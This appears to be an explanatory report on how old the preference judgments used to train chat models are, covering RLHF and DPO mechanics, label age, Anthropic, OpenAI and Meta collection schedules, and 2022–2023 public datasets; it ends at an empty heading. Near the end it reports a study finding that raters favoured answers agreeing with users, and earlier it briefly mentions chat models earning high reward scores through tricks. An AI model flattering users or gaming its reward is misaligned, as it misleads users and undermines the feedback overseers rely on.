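# How often chat models' preference data is renewed: the public evidence

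## What preference data is, and which dates it carries

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini begin as large neural networks that developers train to continue passages from the web, books and computer code. At this stage, a network can finish a sentence but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the network into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model is then trained on preference data, the records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. These records shape much of what users notice as a chat model's manner, including its warmth, its caution and the length of its answers. Developers gather them at particular times and under particular instructions, and a record can stay in use for years.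 Its age therefore matters to anyone who wants to know whose judgments a chat model reflects and when they were made.

### From one comparison to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, an answer that a rater chose and an answer that the rater rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One tells the user to run through the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across. If a rater prefers the second, it becomes the chosen answer and the first becomes the rejected one. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes much the same procedure, in which the model generates several responses to one prompt and human reviewers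 evaluate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

A model can learn from a comparison even when both answers are wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book. Developers use comparisons because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, though training commonly uses only which answer they chose.

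In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pairs first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer and returns a single score r. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer at σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes, over all pairs, the loss

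−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the reward model gives the warm reply 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5, the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of about 82 percent, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.70, and training raises the warm reply's score relative to the blunt one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Once the reward model is ready, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the chat model toward answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

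Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same pairs without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the chat model's own probabilities can be used to score answers. An answer's implicit score depends on how much more probable the model makes it than a frozen reference copy does. Training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues already expected people to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering their own. For cases where the model that wrote the old answers is no longer available, they suggested first training the reference copy on the chosen answers.

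Neither loss includes a date, so training applies the same rule to a comparison from 2022 and one from last week if both are in the training set.

### The dates inside one pair

The rater need not be human. Many developers use an AI judge, a language model that decides which answer is better, as the makers of the public dataset UltraFeedback did in 2023 with GPT-4. A judge of this kind adds one more date to a record that already has several. Take an invented pair from a dataset that its developer describes as "made in 2025":

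| Event | Date | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| A user types the presentation question into a public chatbot | April 2023 | What people ask about |
| Another company finishes training the AI judge | August 2024 | The preferences the judge brings along |
| The developer writes the rating instructions | November 2024 | The stated criteria |
| Two models generate the answers | February 2025 | The style and ability on display |
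| The AI judge picks a winner | March 2025 | The judgment itself |
| The developer publishes the dataset | May 2025 | The latest possible date for everything above |

The answers and the verdict were made in 2025, but the prompt is two years older, and the judge learned what a good answer looks like in 2024 at the latest, probably in part from even older human comparisons. This hardly matters for a question about stage fright, but it could matter a lot for a question about whether a student may use a chatbot for homework, because schools and parents have been changing their minds about that. This judge's verdict of March 2025 cannot reflect an opinion that people formed over the preceding winter, unless the developer put that opinion into the instructions.

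When humans do the rating, there is no judge model with a training date, but the instructions still shape the verdicts. According to Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines*, a trade-press account of a leaked 170-page Apple document, raters first score each reply of a digital assistant on six criteria, including concision, truthfulness and harmfulness. Then they compare two replies on a scale from "much better" to "same". Truthful and harmless replies must rank above more eloquent ones that mislead or do harm, and the rating tool does not allow a top satisfaction score for a reply that is even slightly harmful. Raters must follow the document even if they would weigh these things differently. Their verdicts therefore carry both the date they were given and the date of the instructions.

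### Label age

Label age is the time between when a preference judgment is made and when someone uses the model trained on it. It is measured to the date of use, not release, because people keep using a model for months or years after its developer has finished it. In the invented example, when someone chats in December 2026 with a model trained on that pair, the judgment is 21 months old. The AI judge that made it is 28 months old, which the label age does not show, so both figures are useful when a machine did the judging.

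Developers mix preference data from several sources. For a mixture the natural summary is a weighted mean,

Σ wᵢ(t − dᵢ),

where wᵢ is the share of source i in the mixture (the shares add up to 1), dᵢ the date of its judgments and t the date of use. Say 60 percent of the pairs carry judgments from June 2023 and 40 percent carry judgments from June 2025. In December 2026 the two parts are 42 and 18 months old, and the mean label age is 0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 18 = 32.4 months. Every further month of service adds a month to it, whatever the developer is collecting in the meantime for the next model.

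The figure has three weaknesses. A source's share of the pairs only roughly measures its share of the influence, since developers can train on one source last or longest. A mean of 32 months can also hide a block of very old safety judgments among many new ones about formatting. The most serious problem is that outsiders seldom know dᵢ and often have only the dataset's publication date. Because judgments predate publication, using the publication date for dᵢ gives a minimum label age, and the true age may be much higher.

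### Two reasons to refresh

A developer may refresh preference data, by replacing it or adding to it, because the model has changed. Lambert reports a working assumption among post-training teams that the best pairs are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. (In reinforcement learning proper, the term refers only to the latest version of the model.) Models phrase things differently, so a comparison between two answers that the current model would never write teaches it little about the answers it does write. This is one reason Anthropic and Meta collected new comparisons from their raters week after week in the projects they described in 2022 and 2023.

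*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact account of data that a model has outgrown. At Amazon, where the researchers work, human editors correct machine translations, and the corrected version serves as the chosen answer. When the company switches to a stronger translation model, the corrections on file are still of the old model's translations. *StalePO* calls a dataset stale with respect to a model if, for a non-negligible fraction of its examples, the chosen answer beats the model's own answer on a small subset of quality dimensions and loses to it on all the others. In the paper's notation, Q_k(x, y_w) > Q_k(x, y_b) for each dimension k in that subset, and the reverse holds for the rest, where y_w is the chosen answer and y_b is the one the model now gives unaided.

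By this definition, staleness doesn't depend on a pair's age alone. A pair can go stale within weeks if a much better model arrives, or still be useful after three years if the model being trained has yet to overtake it. Staleness had a large practical effect in Amazon's data. On about 24,000 English-to-Hindi segments, the human corrections were closer to the old system's output in 55 percent of cases and closer to the new model's in 24 percent. Ordinary DPO on these pairs barely changed the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks (−0.4 percentage points), while a method designed to learn from the pairs without imitating them raised it by 14.9 points. Dhaipule and colleagues expect the same problem wherever models are updated faster than new preferences are collected. They tested this only in translation, and correcting a sentence differs from choosing between two chat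 replies, so the figures should not be applied to chat models, although the same mechanism probably operates there.

They also distinguish staleness from a milder problem, the drift between the answers in the training data and those the current model tends to give. Collecting new answers from the current model fixes the drift, but it doesn't fix an old human correction that is now worse than what the model writes itself. In chat, answers and verdicts are mostly renewed together, because each verdict compares two specific answers and new answers therefore need a new one.

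The other reason to refresh is that people's judgments have changed. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) observe that standard methods, including DPO, assume preferences stay fixed. If people's views shift during a long collection, the algorithm treats disagreement between old and new labels as noise and weights both equally. To correct this, they attach a time step t to every judgment and multiply its loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 and monthly steps, a pair one year older than the newest counts for about 28 percent as much.

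The method did better than ordinary DPO when preferences drifted and no worse when they did not. But Son and colleagues had to simulate the drift, for instance by switching partway from one reward model to another as the source of the labels. Their experiments show that a developer with dated judgments could correct for changing preferences. The simulations provide no evidence of how fast real people change their minds about chat answers.

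A developer can keep collecting preference data on its models' latest answers without ever measuring whether people's norms have changed. Each new model writes new answers, raters or an AI judge compare them, and every pair in the new collection round bears a recent date. If the rating instructions or the AI judge date from last year, the new verdicts may apply last year's norms to this year's answers. New human raters could bring new opinions, but nobody would know, because they judge different answers from the ones earlier raters saw. To detect a change, the developer would have to ask people to judge old pairs again under the old instructions and count how many verdicts differ. Frequent collection is therefore good evidence that the answers are current, but rather weak evidence that the norms are.

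### What public documents can date

Technical reports, the papers that developers publish alongside a model, are the best source when they are specific. They can include the number of collection rounds, the weeks between them and the name of the AI judge, whose release date is easy to look up. Many include none of this. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

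A single date is often too simple for purchased preference data, because the data arrives in batches. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, and the vendor then delivers data weekly, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about half a million dollars. He also says that teams discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Because some of the data a developer buys never reaches a final model, news of a large purchase doesn't prove that a model's preference data was renewed.

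A dataset card, the description that accompanies a public dataset, should give clearer dates. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a standard list of questions for these descriptions, one of which covers three separate dates: when the creators collected the data, when the underlying material was created, and when the dataset was first published. A card that answered in full would distinguish the 2023 prompt from the 2025 judgment, but it would still omit the ages of the instructions and the judge, because the list has no question about them. If a card gives only an upload date, the judgments in that version were made no later than that date and may be much older.

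Release notes give the other end of the interval, t, which is the date from which people could use a model or a changed version of it. Developers sometimes also mention in them the behavior they meant to change. The "knowledge cutoff" that often appears beside a model's name applies to the text from which the model learned facts, not to its preference data.

Legal disclosures do little to date preference data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post the period in which they collected their training data, a notice if collection continues, and the dates on which they first used the datasets. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), asks for these only within a "high-level summary". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the dates in two sentences. It lists first use as 2021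 and says collection began in approximately 2018 and continues today, a period that would include any preference judgment the company has ever gathered.

The European Union requires a summary of training content for each general-purpose model, which helps a little in dating preference data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the latest date of data collection as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on the European market on 3 September. That date covers web pages, user conversations, synthetic data and vendor material together, and preference judgments are not listed separately. The summary also lists the models that generated synthetic data: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, and unnamed internal and third-party models. This list is slightly more helpful because it limits how old some of the machine-written text can be, but it does not show whether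 any of those models also acted as judges. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls for an update every six months when a provider trains a model further on data that changes the summary, or sooner if the change is significant, so later versions may allow comparison.

Smaller companies occasionally disclose more. QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, reports in its help page *When were the training data collected* that most of its training data is up to 24 months old when training begins. It uses its small, internally annotated datasets for longer, partly because they cost more to produce, but does not specify whether these include preference pairs. As with Amazon's translators, a company has reason to keep human judgments longer when they cost more.

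Leaked documents mostly give dates for raters' instructions rather than for their judgments. Apple's leaked guidelines are dated 27 January. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) lists version 3.1 in September 2024, version 3.2 that November and version 3.3 in January 2025, with no huge changes between versions. Futurism, a technology news site, described safety guidelines for raters at the data-labeling company Surge AI that were last updated in July 2024. Judgments made under version 3.3 of Apple's guidelines cannot predate it, so its date is the earliest they could have been made, whereas a publication date gives the latest. The version number doesn't show how many judgments Apple's raters made under it or which models learned from them.

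## 2022 to 2024: the collection schedules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta published

OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022, and Meta in 2023 and 2024, published enough about their preference data for outsiders to estimate how old the judgments were. They described who compared the answers and how many comparisons they collected, and Anthropic and Meta (for Llama 2) also gave the number of weeks. The newest of these accounts is more than two years old, and none is a guide to how developers work in 2026. They are still useful for seeing how often developers collected new judgments during a project and what happened to the earlier ones.

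### Collecting judgments while the model trains

Collecting new preference data as a model changes is a practice older than chat models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Raters working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, picked the best of four outputs. The team first trained a reward model on judgments of the original model's outputs. As reinforcement learning changed the model, raters judged its newer outputs, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Each retraining started afresh and made one pass through all the labels collected so far, including the earliest.

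A formula set the pace. With N₀ labels at the start, N planned in total and T = 2 million outputs in the whole run, the team wanted

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/T)²)

labels in hand by the time the model had produced n outputs. Halfway through the run the last bracket equals 0.75, so three quarters of the later labels had to be in by then. If the raters fell behind, training paused.

Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels during training because a reward model that has seen only the original model's outputs may misjudge those of a model that has moved away from them. On the Reddit summaries, raters preferred the summarizer trained with ongoing labels 71 percent of the time over one whose labels all concerned the original model, which often produced inaccurate summaries. On the style tasks, ongoing collection made almost no difference. With 5,000 labels each, the two methods split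 the raters' votes evenly for positive sentiment and 52 to 48 for vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style may take very little data to learn.

Three years later OpenAI applied the method to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance platform Upwork, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 training prompts. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the training set held between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

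About 80 percent of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, a web page for testing OpenAI's models. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the results, says that the earlier model went live in January 2021. The announcement appeared on 27 January 2022, so the contractors must have ranked the answers to those prompts in the 13 months between those dates. The other prompts, which the contractors wrote themselves, could be older.

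OpenAI repeated the collection only in part. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can keep collecting comparisons of its current best model's answers, using them to train a new reward model and then a new chat model. In practice, most of their comparisons were of answers from models trained with SFT alone, and a smaller number were of answers from models that had already been through RLHF.

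The rating instructions changed more than the schedule did. OpenAI revised them during the project as it worked out what it wanted to measure, and it dropped a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because raters had to speculate too much. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because that was what the team really cared about. OpenAI therefore trained the reward model on one order of priorities and graded the finished chat model by another, a difference that the dates of the rankings would not reveal.

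OpenAI tested whether the preferences carried over to other people. It split its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and checked the predictions on the fifth. The models were 69.6 percent accurate on the held-out group, compared with 72.4 percent on contractors whose judgments they had trained on. The drop was small, but everyone in the test worked on the same project in the same period, so the test did not measure whether the preferences would carry over to people asked three years later.

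InstructGPT is also an early documented case of an updated model that used no new preference judgments. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, these were updated versions of the models in the paper, trained with a slightly different method but the same human feedback data.

### The weekly loop

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid US-based crowdworkers to hold conversations with its models. At each turn, the worker saw two possible answers. In one version of the task, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, and training then treated the other answer as the better one.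 Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so their choices reflect their own opinions more directly than choices made under a long set of rules. Those opinions came from a narrow group, since early on about 20 people produced some 80 percent of the data.

The comparisons came in three tranches:

| Tranche | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
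|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Anthropic's initial assistant, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with an early reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models that Anthropic replaced about once a week, for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

In the online phase the team worked in a loop:

1. Train the best chat model possible against the current reward model.
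2. Put it in front of the crowdworkers, together with several earlier snapshots, and collect comparisons.
3. Mix the new comparisons with all the existing ones and train a new reward model from scratch on the mixture.
4. Train a new chat model against the new reward model, and return to step 2.

Anthropic included the snapshots in step 2 because RLHF makes a model's answers more alike, and it wanted the workers to see some variety. The loop was meant to fix a weakness in the reward model. Early comparisons contained few very good answers, so the reward model was least reliable at the level of quality that training pushed the chat model toward. Comparisons of the latest model's answers supplied more answers of that quality, but they were also harder for the reward model to predict. The final reward model agreed with the workers on 74 percent of held-out comparisons from the base tranche, 70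 percent from the second and 67 percent from the online tranche.

Crowdworkers preferred the online models to models trained on the first two tranches alone, but the online models also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test, on helpfulness only. They trained one chat model using a reward model trained on about 44,000 base comparisons, and another using a reward model trained on the same total number, with about 15,000 from each tranche. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chat model.

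This is good evidence that comparisons of newer, better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of older ones. It is less clear how much the five weeks of online data contributed, since another third of the winning mixture came from the rejection-sampling tranche. The workforce also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved. The test did not measure changes in norms, since nobody asked the workers to judge old pairs again.

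The table also shows that Anthropic collected no harmlessness comparisons in the online phase. Of the 44,000 it had, 42,000, or about 95 percent, concerned answers from the initial assistant. The weekly updates therefore renewed only the helpfulness data, and the models trained in them still learned what counts as harmful from the earlier tranches.

Meta also collected preference data weekly for Llama 2, released in July 2023, but on a far larger scale. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 14 weekly batches with 1,418,091 comparisons in all. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers from different variants of the model, and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last because Meta kept adding annotators and the annotators got faster. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions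 of the chat model during the project, so not every batch was followed by a new version.

Before each new tuning round, Meta collected comparisons of the latest Llama 2-Chat version's answers, for a reason similar to the one Ziegler and colleagues had given. Each improved version wrote somewhat different answers, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the answers it scores no longer resemble those it learned from. As the model improved, the share of pairs in which annotators rated one answer "significantly better" shrank from batch to batch, while the share marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" grew. Meta had also asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, so early and late comparisons would have differed in their prompts as well as their answers. Comparing early and late ratings in such a dataset would therefore show very little about whether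 people's preferences had changed.

Meta also checked annotators' choices in its safety data against its safety guidelines. It discarded every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, because it assumed that people would also prefer the safer answer.

### What became of the older comparisons

Touvron and colleagues kept using older data as they collected new batches. They combined their own comparisons with public datasets, some of which were already one to three years old. Their table of reward-modeling data lists 2,919,326 comparisons, of which 1,418,091 are Meta's. The other 1,501,235, or 51 percent, come from public sources. (The seven public rows add up to 1,502,812, which is also 51 percent.) The public data include Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which many later models also used, and OpenAI's older comparisons of summaries. More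 than a million of the comparisons come from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

The 51 percent describes the data Meta had on file. The share used in training was different because Meta trained two reward models on separate mixtures. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons plus a sample from its safety comparisons and the public datasets. The paper doesn't make the exact proportions clear, but public pairs made up less than half on any reading, since they shared the remainder with Meta's safety pairs. The safety model's mixture was 90 percent safety data, made up of all of Meta's safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The other 10 percent was helpfulness data, both public and Meta's own, so the huge Stack Exchange collection can have been only a small part of the mixture. Meta used all 43,966 comparisons in Anthropic's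 much smaller harmlessness set, so the older public data may have mattered more for judgments about harm than that number suggests.

Meta first used the public data as a stopgap until its own came in. It kept the data because it saw no negative transfer, meaning that the public comparisons did not make the reward models worse at judging Llama 2-Chat's answers. Touvron and colleagues also hoped that the variety would help the reward models generalize and make it harder for the chat model to earn high scores with tricks. The lack of negative transfer is also mildly reassuring about norms, because large-scale disagreement between the older raters and Meta's annotators should have hurt accuracy on Meta's fresh comparisons. But Meta measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons from each batch, and an average over such a test set could easily hide a disagreement about a few sensitive topics.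 The oldest public datasets were also only about three years old at the time.

Old preference data has done less well on its own. In 2024 Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, reported that his former team at the AI company Hugging Face had tried to use preference data collected on one model for a different model. The attempt, a small paid contract, failed. This does not contradict Meta's result, because Meta added old comparisons to a large and growing supply of new ones.

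Meta found that discarding old material could make a model worse at some tasks. Besides comparisons, it trained each version of Llama 2-Chat on the best answers from earlier versions, as picked by the reward model. Up to the third version, it used answers from the immediately preceding version only. The third version was worse than its predecessors at some things, such as writing lines that rhyme. Meta brought back the best answers from all earlier versions, and the problem went away. These were model answers rather than human judgments, but the episode helps explain why developers hesitate to discard old data.

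With Llama 3, in July 2024, Meta distinguished more sharply between the data it used to train the reward model and the data it used for DPO. It ran six rounds, each with new preference annotations. In every round, it trained the reward model on all the preference data available by then, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches. The answers in those batches came from the best models of the previous round, so they resembled what the current model would write.

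An old judgment could therefore be dropped from DPO but remain in the reward model's training data. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, notes that the Llama 3 reward model served only as a filter. The latest chat model generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and that answer became an example for the next round of SFT. Meta also used reward-model scores to help identify high-quality training examples. A first-round comparison that was no longer used in DPO still influenced which new answers the chat model learned to imitate.

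If, hypothetically, six equal rounds of preference data arrived four weeks apart, the reward model's judgments would range from 0 to 20 weeks old when the sixth arrived, with an average of 10 weeks, while those used in DPO would all be new. If "all available data" included the Llama 2 comparisons, the reward model's average would be much higher, but DPO's would not change. The statement that a company "trains on its latest preference data" can therefore be accurate for one training stage and wrong for another.

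For both uses, Meta kept only the pairs whose chosen answer raters had marked as "better" or "significantly better". It also let annotators rewrite the chosen answer, which gave some prompts a third, better one. Meta changed some of the model's style without collecting new judgments. In the early rounds, the team noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its mostly model-written training data, and introduced rules that removed or rebalanced such examples. If Llama apologized less, these rules could have been responsible rather than new human feedback.

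### Label age during a project and after it

The Llama 2 schedule is regular enough to calculate with. Suppose that 14 batches of equal size arrive a week apart. On the day of the last delivery, the first batch is 13 weeks old and the last is 0 weeks old, so the mean label age is

(0 + 1 + … + 13) / 14 = 6.5 weeks.

A year later, if the developer has added nothing, every batch is 52 weeks older and the mean is 58.5 weeks.

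Llama 2's last four batches contained 55 percent of the comparisons, and the first seven only 20 percent. Weighting each batch by its size cuts the mean age of the comparisons at the last delivery by almost half, to 3.7 weeks. A year later the weighted mean is 55.7 weeks, and the weighting hardly matters because 52 of those weeks passed after collection ended.

These figures leave out the public data. If a quarter of a reward model's training mixture were 78-week-old public comparisons, the mean age on the last delivery day would rise from 3.7 to about 22 weeks. The one-quarter share and the 78-week age are invented, since Meta did not publish the ages of the public judgments, but a modest share of old data is enough to undo most of the benefit of a weekly schedule.

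Meta collected comparisons every week for 14 weeks to build Llama 2, but a weekly schedule during development doesn't show what happens after release. Anyone who downloaded the model received a fixed file that later annotation could not change. Anyone still running that file in December 2026 is using human judgments that are at least 40 months old. A company that serves its model over the internet can replace it at any time, but, as the InstructGPT footnote shows, the replacement may have been trained on the same comparisons.

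The way developers buy preference data also encourages collection in bursts. The small contract that Lambert describes lasts six weeks and costs roughly $500,000. The first weeks go largely to calibration with the vendor. By the fourth or fifth week the buyer hopes to see its model improve, and the last deliveries should be the most useful. Buyers can't easily move these weeks to suit their research, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead and experts in demand, for instance in mathematics or programming, need booking well in advance. If a team falls behind with its training, raters may still be comparing answers from models it has little confidence in. The team can also end up with data that doesn't fit its training software and goes stale before anyone uses it.

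Larger developers buy far more. Interconnects estimates that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for the final model alone, enough for 20 to 40 of the small contracts. The estimate is rough because it rests on the published Llama 2 numbers and on rumors. The same article counts five rounds of preference training for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. It says teams work in rounds because vendors deliver that way anyway and because a series of small training runs lets a team check that it is on track before it commits to a big one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave a technical reason, which was to keep the reward model accurate on the current model's answers. None of these reasons involves people changing their minds. The vendors' calendars and changes in the models set all the published schedules from these years, and any renewal of norms would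 have been a side effect.

### After Llama 3

By the summer of 2024, Interconnects was already calling the data practices of InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 paper antiquated in style and scale. Models were by then writing most of the example answers for SFT, and the article describes preference judgments as the only part of the process that still depended on human data. Open developers without Meta's budget were looking for ways to use AI judges instead. Large companies still paid human reviewers in 2026, but the schedules of 2022 to 2024 do not show how those reviewers work.

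The public information on Llama 4, released in April 2025, covers training stages and data pruning rather than a collection schedule. *llama 4*, a page of technical notes, quotes Meta's announcement that it had "revamped" its post-training: a light round of SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO. Meta had found that SFT and DPO could constrain the model too much. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of the published material, gives the same sequence. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Meta removed the half of the training examples that were easiest for other Llama models to predict, and 95 percent of one dataset for Behemoth, the largest model in the family. This pruning selects examples by difficulty regardless of age, so it would remove an easy example from 2025 and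 keep a hard one from 2023.

Outsiders can't tell from the order of the stages when people made the preference judgments or how many rounds there were, but the order does affect what else they can infer. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and each one is scored, so the answers are as current as possible. The scores may come from automatic checks, such as whether a calculation is correct, or from a reward model. With a reward model, the answers can be a second old while the human judgments behind the scores are years old. In 2022, Anthropic's workers had to compare new answers every week to keep the reward model up to date. As more of the training runs online, new answers become weaker evidence of recent human judgments.

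Meta has since moved on to another family of models. The menu on its *Llama 4* page for developers now lists Muse Spark 1.2, Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Glimmer above Llama 4 and Llama 3. The 14 batches of 2023 were collected for Llama 2, two generations before Llama 4.

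## 2022 and 2023: the public datasets that later models kept using

Meta started from public comparisons and could add more than a million of its own, but most developers outside the largest companies had only the public ones. Those developers repeatedly used seven datasets from 2022 and 2023, and people were still training models on at least one of them in the summer of 2026. All seven contain judgments except WildChat, which contains only conversations.

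In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date, inferred from a paper that describes the data or a project that used it.

| Dataset | When people or models produced it | Size | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | By April 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Paid crowdworkers |
| Stanford Human Preferences | By April 2023 | About 385,000 comparisons | Reddit readers, through their votes |
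| OpenAssistant | Until 12 April 2023 | 161,443 messages, 461,292 quality ratings | More than 13,500 volunteers |
| UltraFeedback | Probably July to October 2023 | 255,864 rated answers to 63,967 prompts | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer (Nvidia) | By November 2023 | 37,120 rated answers | About 200 paid contractors |
| Chatbot Arena votes | From 2023 on | Varies by release | Visitors to the website |
| WildChat | 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations | Nobody |

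### The human judges and their instructions

HH-RLHF consists of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic gathered in batches, some of them weekly. The paper describing them appeared in April 2022, so in December 2026 the judgments are at least 56 months old. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, though Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was a poor one. Since the two groups disagreed this much in the same period, a similar rate of disagreement between people in 2026 and the 2022 workers would not by itself show that norms had changed.

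OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, gave its judges much more detailed rules. The project began in December 2022, according to *OpenAssistant Project*, a set of personal notes in Korean. The dataset card gives 12 April 2023 as the last day of collection for this version. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that volunteers wrote the prompts and nearly all the answers, then ranked competing answers to the same message. Several people ranked each set independently, and a voting procedure merged their rankings into one. The dataset also records when each message was collected, so it is unusually easy to date.

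The volunteers had to rank answers by the project's guidelines, not their personal beliefs. Accuracy and helpfulness came first, and length was not supposed to count. An answer that admitted ignorance ranked below a correct one but above a wrong one. Volunteers also had to mark down answers without adequate warnings or caveats. On subjects such as medicine and law, the guidelines called for a reminder that a language model can be wrong and that the user should consult a professional before acting. The project settled on this amount of caution within months of ChatGPT's release, and a model trained on the rankings today learns the same amount, whether or not its users still want it.

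For HelpSteer, Nvidia hired about 200 contractors in the United States through Scale AI. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *HelpSteer* that the contractors first had to pass a test on 35 sample answers. They then rated each answer separately, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Anyone who wants preference pairs therefore has to derive them by comparing the ratings of two answers to the same prompt. Helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness (0.85) and only weakly with verbosity (0.26), which gives some idea of what the contractors meant by "helpful".

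Each record in Stanford Human Preferences contains a question from Reddit, two answers from other Reddit users, and a label for the answer that readers upvoted more. The readers had no instructions for judging the answers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2024)* used an AI judge on this data, with a prompt stating that people upvote answers that are helpful and relevant, but also ones that are interesting or entertaining. Developers who train chatbots on these votes are therefore shaping the chatbots' answers with opinions about comments written by people. The Korean notes put the dataset at about 385,000 comparisons and list it among the training data for OpenAssistant's reward models, so the votes must date from April 2023 or earlier.

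Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, receive answers from two models and vote for the answer they prefer. The website has gathered votes over several years, so the name "Chatbot Arena" alone in a training recipe does not show when the votes were cast.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these human judges favored answers that agreed with the user. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was in conversations where the user had made a claim. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. For Chatbot Arena, the figures were 28.4 and 19.8 percent. The remaining pairs in both datasets were ties. In many of these cases, the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

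The datasets differed most when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader classed as invalid. In these cases, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, a more recent dataset with annotators in five countries, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the year from differences in procedure, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, so it does not show that people have grown less fond of flattery. Arena visitors judge answers to their own questions, Anthropic's crowdworkers played the part of a user, and Community Alignment was built to study differences in values.

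### Conversations without judgments

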